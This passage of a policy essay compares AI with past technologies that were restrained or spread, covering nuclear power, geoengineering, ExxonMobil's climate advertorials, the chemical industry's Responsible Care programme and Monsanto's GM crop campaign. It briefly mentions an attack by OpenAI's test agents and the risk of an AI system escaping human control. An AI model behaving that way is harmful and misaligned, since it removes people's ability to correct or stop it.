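| Supersonic airliner | Very high | Prestige, doubtful profit | Three projects | Easy | Noise |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Low for a trained biologist | Discoveries; profit came later | Few laboratories | Hard | None |
| Cloned or edited babies | Moderate | Small market | Many clinics and laboratories | Hard before a birth | Likely, to the child |
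| Nuclear power | Very high | Uncertain profit | Governments and utilities | Easy | Rare accidents |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Great military gain | A few dozen capable states | Possible with inspectors | Two destroyed cities |
| Textile machines | Low | Large, quick profit | Many mill owners | Easy at home, hard abroad | Lost livelihoods |
| Frontier AI | Very high, but lower for followers | Large profit and military gain | A few leaders, more followers | Mixed | Incidents, but no catastrophe |

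Frontier AI, like nuclear technology, is expensive to develop. A government can find a site that needs thousands of specialised chips more easily than it can find a biologist's lab bench. But the analogy weakens over time. A bomb still requires enriched uranium or plutonium after eighty years, while the cost of matching an existing AI model keeps falling. Controls that work on the leading companies today may therefore fail in a few years, when more groups can copy their models.

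AI's expected gains are closer to those of textile machines and the atomic bomb than to those of supersonic airliners and cloning, which offered their builders little and did not spread. According to Maas, one factor that made restraint easier was that some projects took a long time and yielded no profitable product along the way. Boeing could not sell an unfinished supersonic airliner, but an AI company can sell each model it makes on the way to superintelligence and use the money to build the next one.

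More encouragingly, only a handful of companies lead in AI. Few laboratories led in recombinant DNA in 1974, so Berg could reach most of the people whose cooperation he needed with one letter. The AI company leaders who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the government to act instead, because their companies were competing. The biologists also competed, but for discoveries, and none had to justify a seven-month delay to shareholders.

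Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are computing, so AI development is only partly detectable. Biological weapons show what can happen without inspections. The treaty banning them took effect a month after the Asilomar conference, as *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes. It had no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme despite having signed the treaty.

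Visible harm has helped campaigners in the past. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and sonic booms over Oklahoma City let Americans hear what supersonic travel would sound like before anyone had built the airliner. AI has also produced alarming incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's test agents, but if people lost control of an AI system, they might not get a chance to correct the mistake. AI Impacts notes that someone worried about nuclear waste will think two plants are about twice as bad as one, whereas a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone. A ban that fails once in a hundred cases would be a great success with reactors or edited embryos, but might be a disaster with superintelligence.

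The gain to the builder seems to matter most across these cases. But five features, each high or low, make 32 possible combinations, and six technologies can cover at most six of them. Someone who chose slightly different cases could easily conclude that cost or detection mattered more.

### The search for resisted temptations

AI Impacts has tried to collect more cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for situations where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. This definition excludes a government that gives up nuclear weapons for its own safety, and mostly excludes the supersonic airliner, which was not expected to be very profitable.

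The researcher Jeffrey Heninger completed case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. Geoengineering includes spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but scientists and small campaign groups have blocked even modest experiments. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines.

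AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, particularly when regulators enforce them. It also thinks regulators are cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Scientists have a lot of influence early in a technology's development. When the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years. AI is well past that early stage, and many thousands of people's careers depend on it.

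AI Impacts raises the best objection to its own findings, which is that a technology that would benefit society may not tempt anyone to develop it. A cooler planet would be worth trillions, but no company could charge everyone who benefited. Vaccine makers could not have kept most of the value of the lives an earlier vaccine would have saved. AI companies can charge for what they build, so they face a stronger temptation than anyone in these three cases did.

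Other critics doubt that the examples belong together. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, commented on Grace's essay about slowing AI that its examples "seem pretty different in nature", and that some did not really seem to be about slowing AI. Lists of past restraint also mix different kinds of cases. A country that never builds a reactor, a laboratory that waits seven months and a company that loses interest in a product can all be counted as not pursuing a technology, but only some of these cases show that people can resist a technology they want.

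The causes are also open to dispute. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars after 1900 partly because buyers saw petrol engines as more masculine, but limited batteries are at least as good an explanation. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says that many need much more analysis.

### What gets remembered

People usually forget technologies that nobody built, such as the nuclear-powered aircraft the US once planned. Maas adds that when a state abandons a technology, historians may assume it could never have worked, and so miss a case of restraint.

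The effect on our impressions can be large. Let *s* be the share of predicted technologies that spread, *a* the chance that we remember one that spread, and *b* the chance that we remember one that didn't. The share that seems to have spread is:

*sa* ÷ (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Suppose experts call 100 technologies unstoppable and 50 of them spread. If we remember 90 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures, we will recall 45 successes and 10 failures, and the experts will seem to have been right 82 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent.

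Hindsight can also make an outcome seem more likely than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a little-known nineteenth-century war and judge how likely each possible result had been. Those he had told the result rated it as more likely than those he had not. A historian who knows that the power loom replaced the handloom may likewise overestimate how likely that was.

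The blog essay *Cryonics and Technological Inevitability* asks why nobody flew a hot-air balloon before the Montgolfier brothers in the 1780s, although people had had fire and cloth for thousands of years. It argues that we see progress as inevitable because we have only experienced surviving and triumphing. The same bias weakens Heilbroner's point that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, because nobody can list the discoveries that several people could have made in 1850 but none did.

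Projects that search for restraint have the opposite bias. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and reading, so it tends to find technologies that somebody resisted. Such a collection can disprove the claim that restraint never happens and suggest how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out failed attempts.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* came closer to a neutral sample, though it studied a different question, whether technologies leap ahead after a pause. It drew on two existing collections, one with 135 entries and one with 21 case studies, instead of searching for cases that fitted. But most entries in the larger collection record how much of something people produced and at what cost, so a technology that nobody ever built could not appear in it.

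A fair sample would have to start with the predictions. A researcher could list every technology that witnesses before Congress, or writers in a few chosen newspapers, called inevitable or unstoppable between 1950 and 1990, so that failed predictions are included along with famous ones. Readers who did not know the outcomes would then record exactly what each person thought was inevitable, because a technology can arrive on time and still spread far less than predicted, as nuclear power did.

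The researcher would also need to decide in advance when to judge the outcome. In the early 1990s, the US military's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think". A researcher judging AI then could have classed it as an abandoned technology.

Some technologies on the list would have failed because they did not work or nobody wanted them, and these failures are weak evidence about whether people can stop something useful. The researcher would have to separate them from cases of real restraint, and compare both with promising technologies that nobody called inevitable. People mostly call a technology unstoppable when somebody is trying to stop it, so the list would contain unusually many controversial ones. Even with 100 predictions, the share that came true would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

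## How oil, chemical and seed companies spoke of responsibility

People may be responsible for the harm a technology does even if nobody could have stopped the technology. Companies that sold oil, chemicals and genetically modified seeds argued publicly about this for decades. Researchers have since compared an oil company's advertisements with its private papers, checked chemical companies' promises against their pollution, and asked Europeans why they distrusted the people behind the modified crops.

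### ExxonMobil and its customers

From the 1970s, Mobil and later ExxonMobil bought space in the *New York Times* for "advertorials", advertisements written like opinion columns. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) compared 76 advertorials that took a position on climate change with 32 internal company documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists and their co-authors. The texts date from 1972 to 2014.

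Software counted words and phrases and scored how unevenly two collections used each one. If a term appears *a* times in the advertorials, which contain 34,141 words, and *b* times in the internal documents, which contain 69,802, its score is:

(*a* ÷ 34,141) ÷ (*a* ÷ 34,141 + *b* ÷ 69,802)

A score of 1 means the term appears only in the advertorials, 0 means it appears only in the internal documents, and 0.5 means it appears equally often in both. "Demand", for example, appears about 12 times per 10,000 words in the advertorials and 3 times in the internal documents, so it scores 0.80.

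| Term | Advertorials | Internal documents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "consumers" | 21 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "risk" or "risks" | 49 | 7 | 0.93 |
| "demand" | 40 | 21 | 0.80 |
| "needs" | 36 | 22 | 0.77 |
| "fossil fuel" | 9 | 144 | 0.11 |
| "fossil fuel combustion" | 1 | 48 | 0.04 |

Supran and Oreskes also ran a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, and then read the advertorials to see how each defined the problem, its cause and its remedy. They called one pattern the "Fossil Fuel Savior" frame. In this frame, world energy demand is bound to grow, only fossil fuels can meet most of it, and climate change is a risk that comes with serving customers.

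In 2007 ExxonMobil wrote that coal, oil and gas would "remain indispensable" to meeting growth in demand until 2030. A year later it wrote that oil and gas "will be called upon", without saying by whom. In three advertorials from 2005 it forecast that wind and solar power would meet about 1 per cent of world energy demand by 2030, a share they passed years ago. It also advised readers to heat their homes efficiently, improve their mileage and calculate their household's emissions. In a 1982 memo, by contrast, someone at Exxon acknowledged a connection between "Exxon's major business" and the rise in carbon dioxide.

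The necessity claim and the demand claim protect a producer in different ways. If people must have oil, the company can't be expected to sell less of it, and if customers cause the emissions, the company isn't responsible for those emissions. But the two claims are hard to reconcile, because customers who have no alternative to fossil fuels haven't really chosen them.

Lawyers for oil companies have blamed emissions on consumer demand in court. In 2018 Theodore Boutrous, a lawyer for Chevron, defended five oil companies, including ExxonMobil, against Californian cities that wanted compensation for climate damage. He attributed emissions to "the way people are living their lives". The judge dismissed the case and asked whether it would be fair to ignore "our own responsibility in the use of fossil fuels". Supran and Oreskes count this as a success for the companies' framing, but the success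 was probably limited, because the judge dismissed the case mainly on the grounds that global warming was a problem for Congress, the president and diplomats to solve.

Some of the differences in wording come from the type of text. Advertisers don't write "et al.", for example, and that isn't evidence of a cover-up. The company also named its product in the advertorials, which mention "fossil fuels", in the plural, more than three times as often per word as the scientific papers do. It mostly presented fossil fuels to newspaper readers as something people need, while its scientists discussed them as a source of carbon dioxide. A word count alone can't show that difference, so the argument depends on how Supran and Oreskes read the advertorials as well as on the software.

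ExxonMobil's reply was mostly about who had done the research. Scientific American's *Exxon Mobil's Messaging Shifted Blame for Warming to Consumers* quotes company spokesperson Casey Norton, who called the research "clearly part of a litigation strategy". Norton said the Rockefeller Family Fund, which helps finance climate lawsuits, had paid for the study, and that Oreskes had failed to disclose being on retainer with a law firm that represents many of the plaintiffs. Supran and Oreskes answered that the firm had never funded their studies or reviewed their data before publication.

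Norton also said the method was discredited. An ExxonMobil vice-president had earlier accused Supran and Oreskes of mixing up Mobil's statements with Exxon's documents in a 2017 study. They replied that they had attributed every advertorial to the right company, according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. The vice-president's objection has some force against the 2021 study too. Exxon and Mobil merged only in 1999, and almost half the words in the advertorials are Mobil's, whereas the internal documents are Exxon's. Differences between them therefore don't always show one company saying different things in public and private. Supran and Oreskes argue that the merged company inherited responsibility for both.

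The advertorials show how a company can use the idea of shared responsibility without lying, because drivers do burn the petrol. Mobil called a 1996 advertorial "Climate change: we're all in this together", and between 2004 and 2006 BP popularized the idea of a personal carbon footprint. Supran and Oreskes cite an experiment in which messages about individual behaviour made people less willing to change their own habits and to support candidates who favoured climate action. An AI company could make a similar argument about jobs, because employers decide whom to lay off. The argument would be more convincing if the company also said what it would refuse to sell to employers.

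### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Industry polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could suffer for a careless one's accident.

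The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that began in the mid-1980s and had versions in 45 countries by 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade association, adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. This fits a pattern Nash describes, in which trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

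The American version had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it didn't limit members' emissions. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could in theory comply by using less paper in the office. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the programme's first decade, the association expelled nobody for falling short.

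King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members polluted less than companies that had never joined. They could make this comparison because, since 1987, American law had required factories to report their toxic chemical releases. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

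They weighted each chemical by how little of it a company could spill before it had to report the accident. The limit was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then allowed for the fact that large plants and some products are dirtier than others:

relative emissions = weighted emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

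A positive figure means that a plant is dirtier than similar plants. They averaged these figures to rate each company.

Companies that polluted heavily for their size and type were more likely to belong to the Responsible Care programme, as were large companies, those with well-known names and those that made mainly chemicals. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members' annual rate of cutting weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, compared with about 2 points for members.

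King and Lenox explain this by adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the least desirable participants. If outsiders can't tell whether a member keeps to the code, a dirty company gains as much reputation from membership as a clean one, and needs it more. Membership also works as a kind of insurance, because after an accident the company can point out that it followed accepted practice. Under less public pressure, it may then make less effort.

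The evidence that dirty companies joined is stronger than the evidence that joining slowed their improvement. When King and Lenox compared each company's relative emissions with its own earlier record, the slower improvement was no longer statistically significant, though few companies had joined or left in those years, which made an effect hard to detect. They were more confident that the programme hadn't helped. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully than other companies. A dirty company also has an innocent reason to join, since it has the most to learn from the others.

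The membership included poor performers from the start and did not get worse over time. Companies that joined after 1990 were dirtier than non-members, but so were those that left. Bad companies were therefore not gradually driving out good ones.

When Lenox presented follow-up research in 2002, an industry representative answered that the chemical industry had replaced the programme's old codes with a modern management system and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, The Duke Chronicle, 2002). Lenox agreed that the industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Lenox (2004) reviewed this and later work on the programme in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, and still treated adverse selection as a central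 difficulty, along with members who shirk and companies that benefit from the industry's better reputation without joining.

King has been more positive about the reforms. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he writes that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance and that some outside threat has to discipline the members. He adds that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". That suggests the criticism changed the rules. But an auditor may certify that a company has a management system without measuring its emissions, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison with non-members for the years after audits began to find out whether certification also reduced pollution.

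King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a programme that American nuclear power companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident. The programme's inspectors twice passed their findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. Nuclear companies could therefore lose a great deal by ignoring their own association.

King and Lenox found that chemical companies that accepted responsibility by joining Responsible Care were, on average, dirtier than those that did not. The same could be true of AI companies that make voluntary commitments, but nobody can yet repeat the test on them. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law made both report the same things in the same units for ten years.

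### Crops that would feed the world

In 1996 the first cargoes of genetically modified (GM) soya and maize reached Europe from the United States. Food companies used them as ingredients in many ordinary products. Regulators had been preparing for the new crops since 1990, and the industry expected little trouble.

Monsanto, the American company that led the business, presented food biotechnology as a necessity. In *Monsanto*, the columnist Monbiot (1999) quotes a 1998 advertisement the company aimed at Europeans: "Worrying about starving future generations won't feed them. Food biotechnology will." Monbiot adds that the company's own advertising agency had warned against this argument. Consultants for Monsanto also asked prominent Africans to sign a statement about biotechnology that read, "Slowing its acceptance is a luxury our hungry world cannot afford." In *Monsanto Sells Hunger*, Monbiot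 (1998) replied that most modern famines come from failures of distribution and democracy, not from low yields.

The campaign also appealed to choice. Spinwatch's *Selling a Revolution* reproduces a British advertisement in which Monsanto called food biotechnology "a matter of opinions" and said people should hear them all. But people who couldn't tell which foods contained GM soya could not act on their opinions.

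Monsanto's advertising campaign cost £1 million in Britain and didn't win the public over. The share of Britons who found GM food unacceptable rose from 38 per cent in October 1997 to 51 per cent in September 1998, according to a Monsanto survey leaked to Greenpeace and reported by BioWorld. Opposition might have risen faster without the advertisements, so these figures don't show that the campaign backfired. Britain's advertising regulator received 14 complaints about the campaign and rejected nine, as Monsanto pointed out in a response on the website of IATP, an American farm-policy group. But the regulator also found that Monsanto had evidence for only 16 of the 20 years of safety testing it claimed.

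European governments stopped authorizing new GM products in April 1998, and in June 1999 their environment ministers established an unofficial moratorium. Large retailers promised to keep GM ingredients out of their own-brand products.

Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) held 55 focus-group sessions in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain for *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, a study known as PABE and funded by the European Commission. They also interviewed officials, scientists, companies and campaigners about what those groups thought the public believed, and listed ten "myths" the groups held about ordinary people.

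Most participants knew little about genetics, but their objections to GM food seldom depended on mistakes about it. The belief that people opposed GM food because they didn't understand the science was therefore one myth. Participants relied on what they knew of institutions, and many mentioned BSE, or mad cow disease. British authorities had said it posed no danger to people, then admitted in 1996 that it probably did. Insiders thought this scandal had destroyed the public's trust, but participants described it as typical of how institutions behave and named many similar cases.

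Another myth was that the public demanded zero risk. Participants took it for granted that nobody could predict all the effects of a new technology, and distrusted officials who claimed otherwise. They asked whether the crops were needed enough to justify the uncertainty, who had decided that they were, and who would benefit.

Claims of necessity therefore mattered a great deal, and participants received Monsanto's poorly. They thought feeding poor countries was a worthy aim but doubted that the companies would pursue it. They accepted that companies exist to make money, as long as someone regulates them, but reacted strongly against companies that presented themselves as humanitarian. AI executives who write about curing disease without mentioning revenue, as Altman and Amodei did in their 2024 essays, may get the same reaction.

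Participants wanted labels for reasons besides avoiding a health risk. Labels would let them boycott GM products to "send a message" to manufacturers, help doctors trace any long-term harm, and show that the companies had nothing to hide. In a 2001 survey of the European Union, 94.6 per cent of people wanted the right to choose whether to eat GM food, according to GMWatch's *CropGen report highlights absence of evidence on food safety* (2001), although almost anyone would say yes if asked whether they wanted the right to choose.

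Marris and colleagues found the same arguments in all five countries and across groups they had recruited to differ from one another. This may be partly because every group followed much the same discussion guide. Focus groups also can't show how many people hold an opinion. But the explanation for distrust is plausible, and it implies that better publicity wouldn't have solved the problem. Marris and colleagues advised institutions to admit past errors and uncertainty, explain how they had weighed competing interests, and punish mismanagement heavily.

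Many participants felt that they had no influence over what was happening to their food, and some described change as almost unstoppable. But in the same years, public opposition was persuading governments to suspend approvals and supermarkets to change their recipes. People can feel powerless as individuals even while they are succeeding as a group. The resignation that researchers now find among people who talk about AI is therefore weak evidence that those people can't affect it.

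### "GM Nation?"

In summer 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. The government promised to consider the views of ordinary people along with those of its expert advisers, according to *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006). Organizers had held workshops beforehand, mostly with people who weren't active on the issue, to find out what the debate should cover. The themes that emerged included choice, the need for information, uncertainty and trust, according to Open University course material. Marris and colleagues had heard much the same in their focus groups.

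More than 36,000 people volunteered to fill in a questionnaire, and they were overwhelmingly against GM crops. *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) describes a survey that put equivalent questions to a representative sample of 1,363 people soon afterwards and found much more ambivalence, alongside outright opposition. The debate's official evaluators concluded that it had exaggerated the strength of anti-GM feeling, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

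A large number of replies doesn't correct this kind of bias. Suppose a third of the public strongly opposes GM crops, and these people are ten times as likely as everyone else to fill in the questionnaire. If 10 of every 200 other people reply, 50 of every 100 strong opponents will. Strong opponents would then make up 50 of every 60 replies, or 83 per cent, whether 600 people answered or 36,000.

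The organizers had foreseen the problem and set up ten closed discussion groups as a check on the people who came to public meetings. In TSO's *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), a House of Commons committee blamed the government for the result. It said ministers had provided too little money and set an "absurdly tight deadline", and that the scientific and economic reviews meant to inform the debate had come out too late. The committee thought the debate had mostly reached people who already had opinions about GM.

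People chose whether to fill in the questionnaires, so the answers are a poor guide to how many opposed GM crops. They are a better guide to why people opposed them, and the Commission's focus groups, whose participants hadn't volunteered for a public campaign, gave similar reasons. Politicians who want to let society decide about AI would have to settle in advance what the result could change. In March 2004 the British government approved one GM maize with conditions, and its developer, Bayer, abandoned it within weeks.

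### Warnings and requests for rules

Unlike all these companies, AI leaders warn the public about their own product. ExxonMobil's advertorials were milder than Exxon's private papers, whereas Amodei has publicly said that AI could escape human control. However, outsiders have seen few of the AI companies' internal documents, and Exxon's became public only decades after its scientists wrote them.

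Supran and Oreskes object that ExxonMobil described warming as a risk when it was already happening. "Risk" is the right word for an AI catastrophe, which hasn't happened, but it would be misleading for job losses or cyberattacks that have already occurred.

Warnings can protect a company as well as the public. Tobacco companies have told courts that everybody knew smoking was dangerous and that smokers had accepted the danger. Supran and Oreskes think oil companies could use their old advertorials to make the same argument. An AI company might try this defence against a customer who ignored its warnings, but it would be weak against someone who never used its models. A public warning also proves that the company knew of the danger, which could help a plaintiff show that it was careless.

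If people respond to AI as the focus groups responded to GM crops, they should be more likely to believe AI leaders who admit uncertainty, but they should also ask why anyone needs a technology that its makers fear. The leaders usually answer by citing the benefits and the race against China. People may find these benefits more convincing than those Monsanto claimed, because they can try a chatbot themselves, whereas GM soya gave European shoppers no benefit they could notice.

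Some AI leaders have also asked for binding rules. Companies in other industries have supported regulation before, but in general terms. Members of Responsible Care promised to help create "responsible laws, regulations and standards", and ExxonMobil says that it supports the Paris climate agreement. Amodei's request is unusual because it is specific and would constrain his own company, since government could block Anthropic's models. It would also create an informed outsider who can impose a penalty, which King and Lenox found the chemical industry lacked. Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, who could become informed, but the voluntary accord gives the auditors no power to punish anyone.
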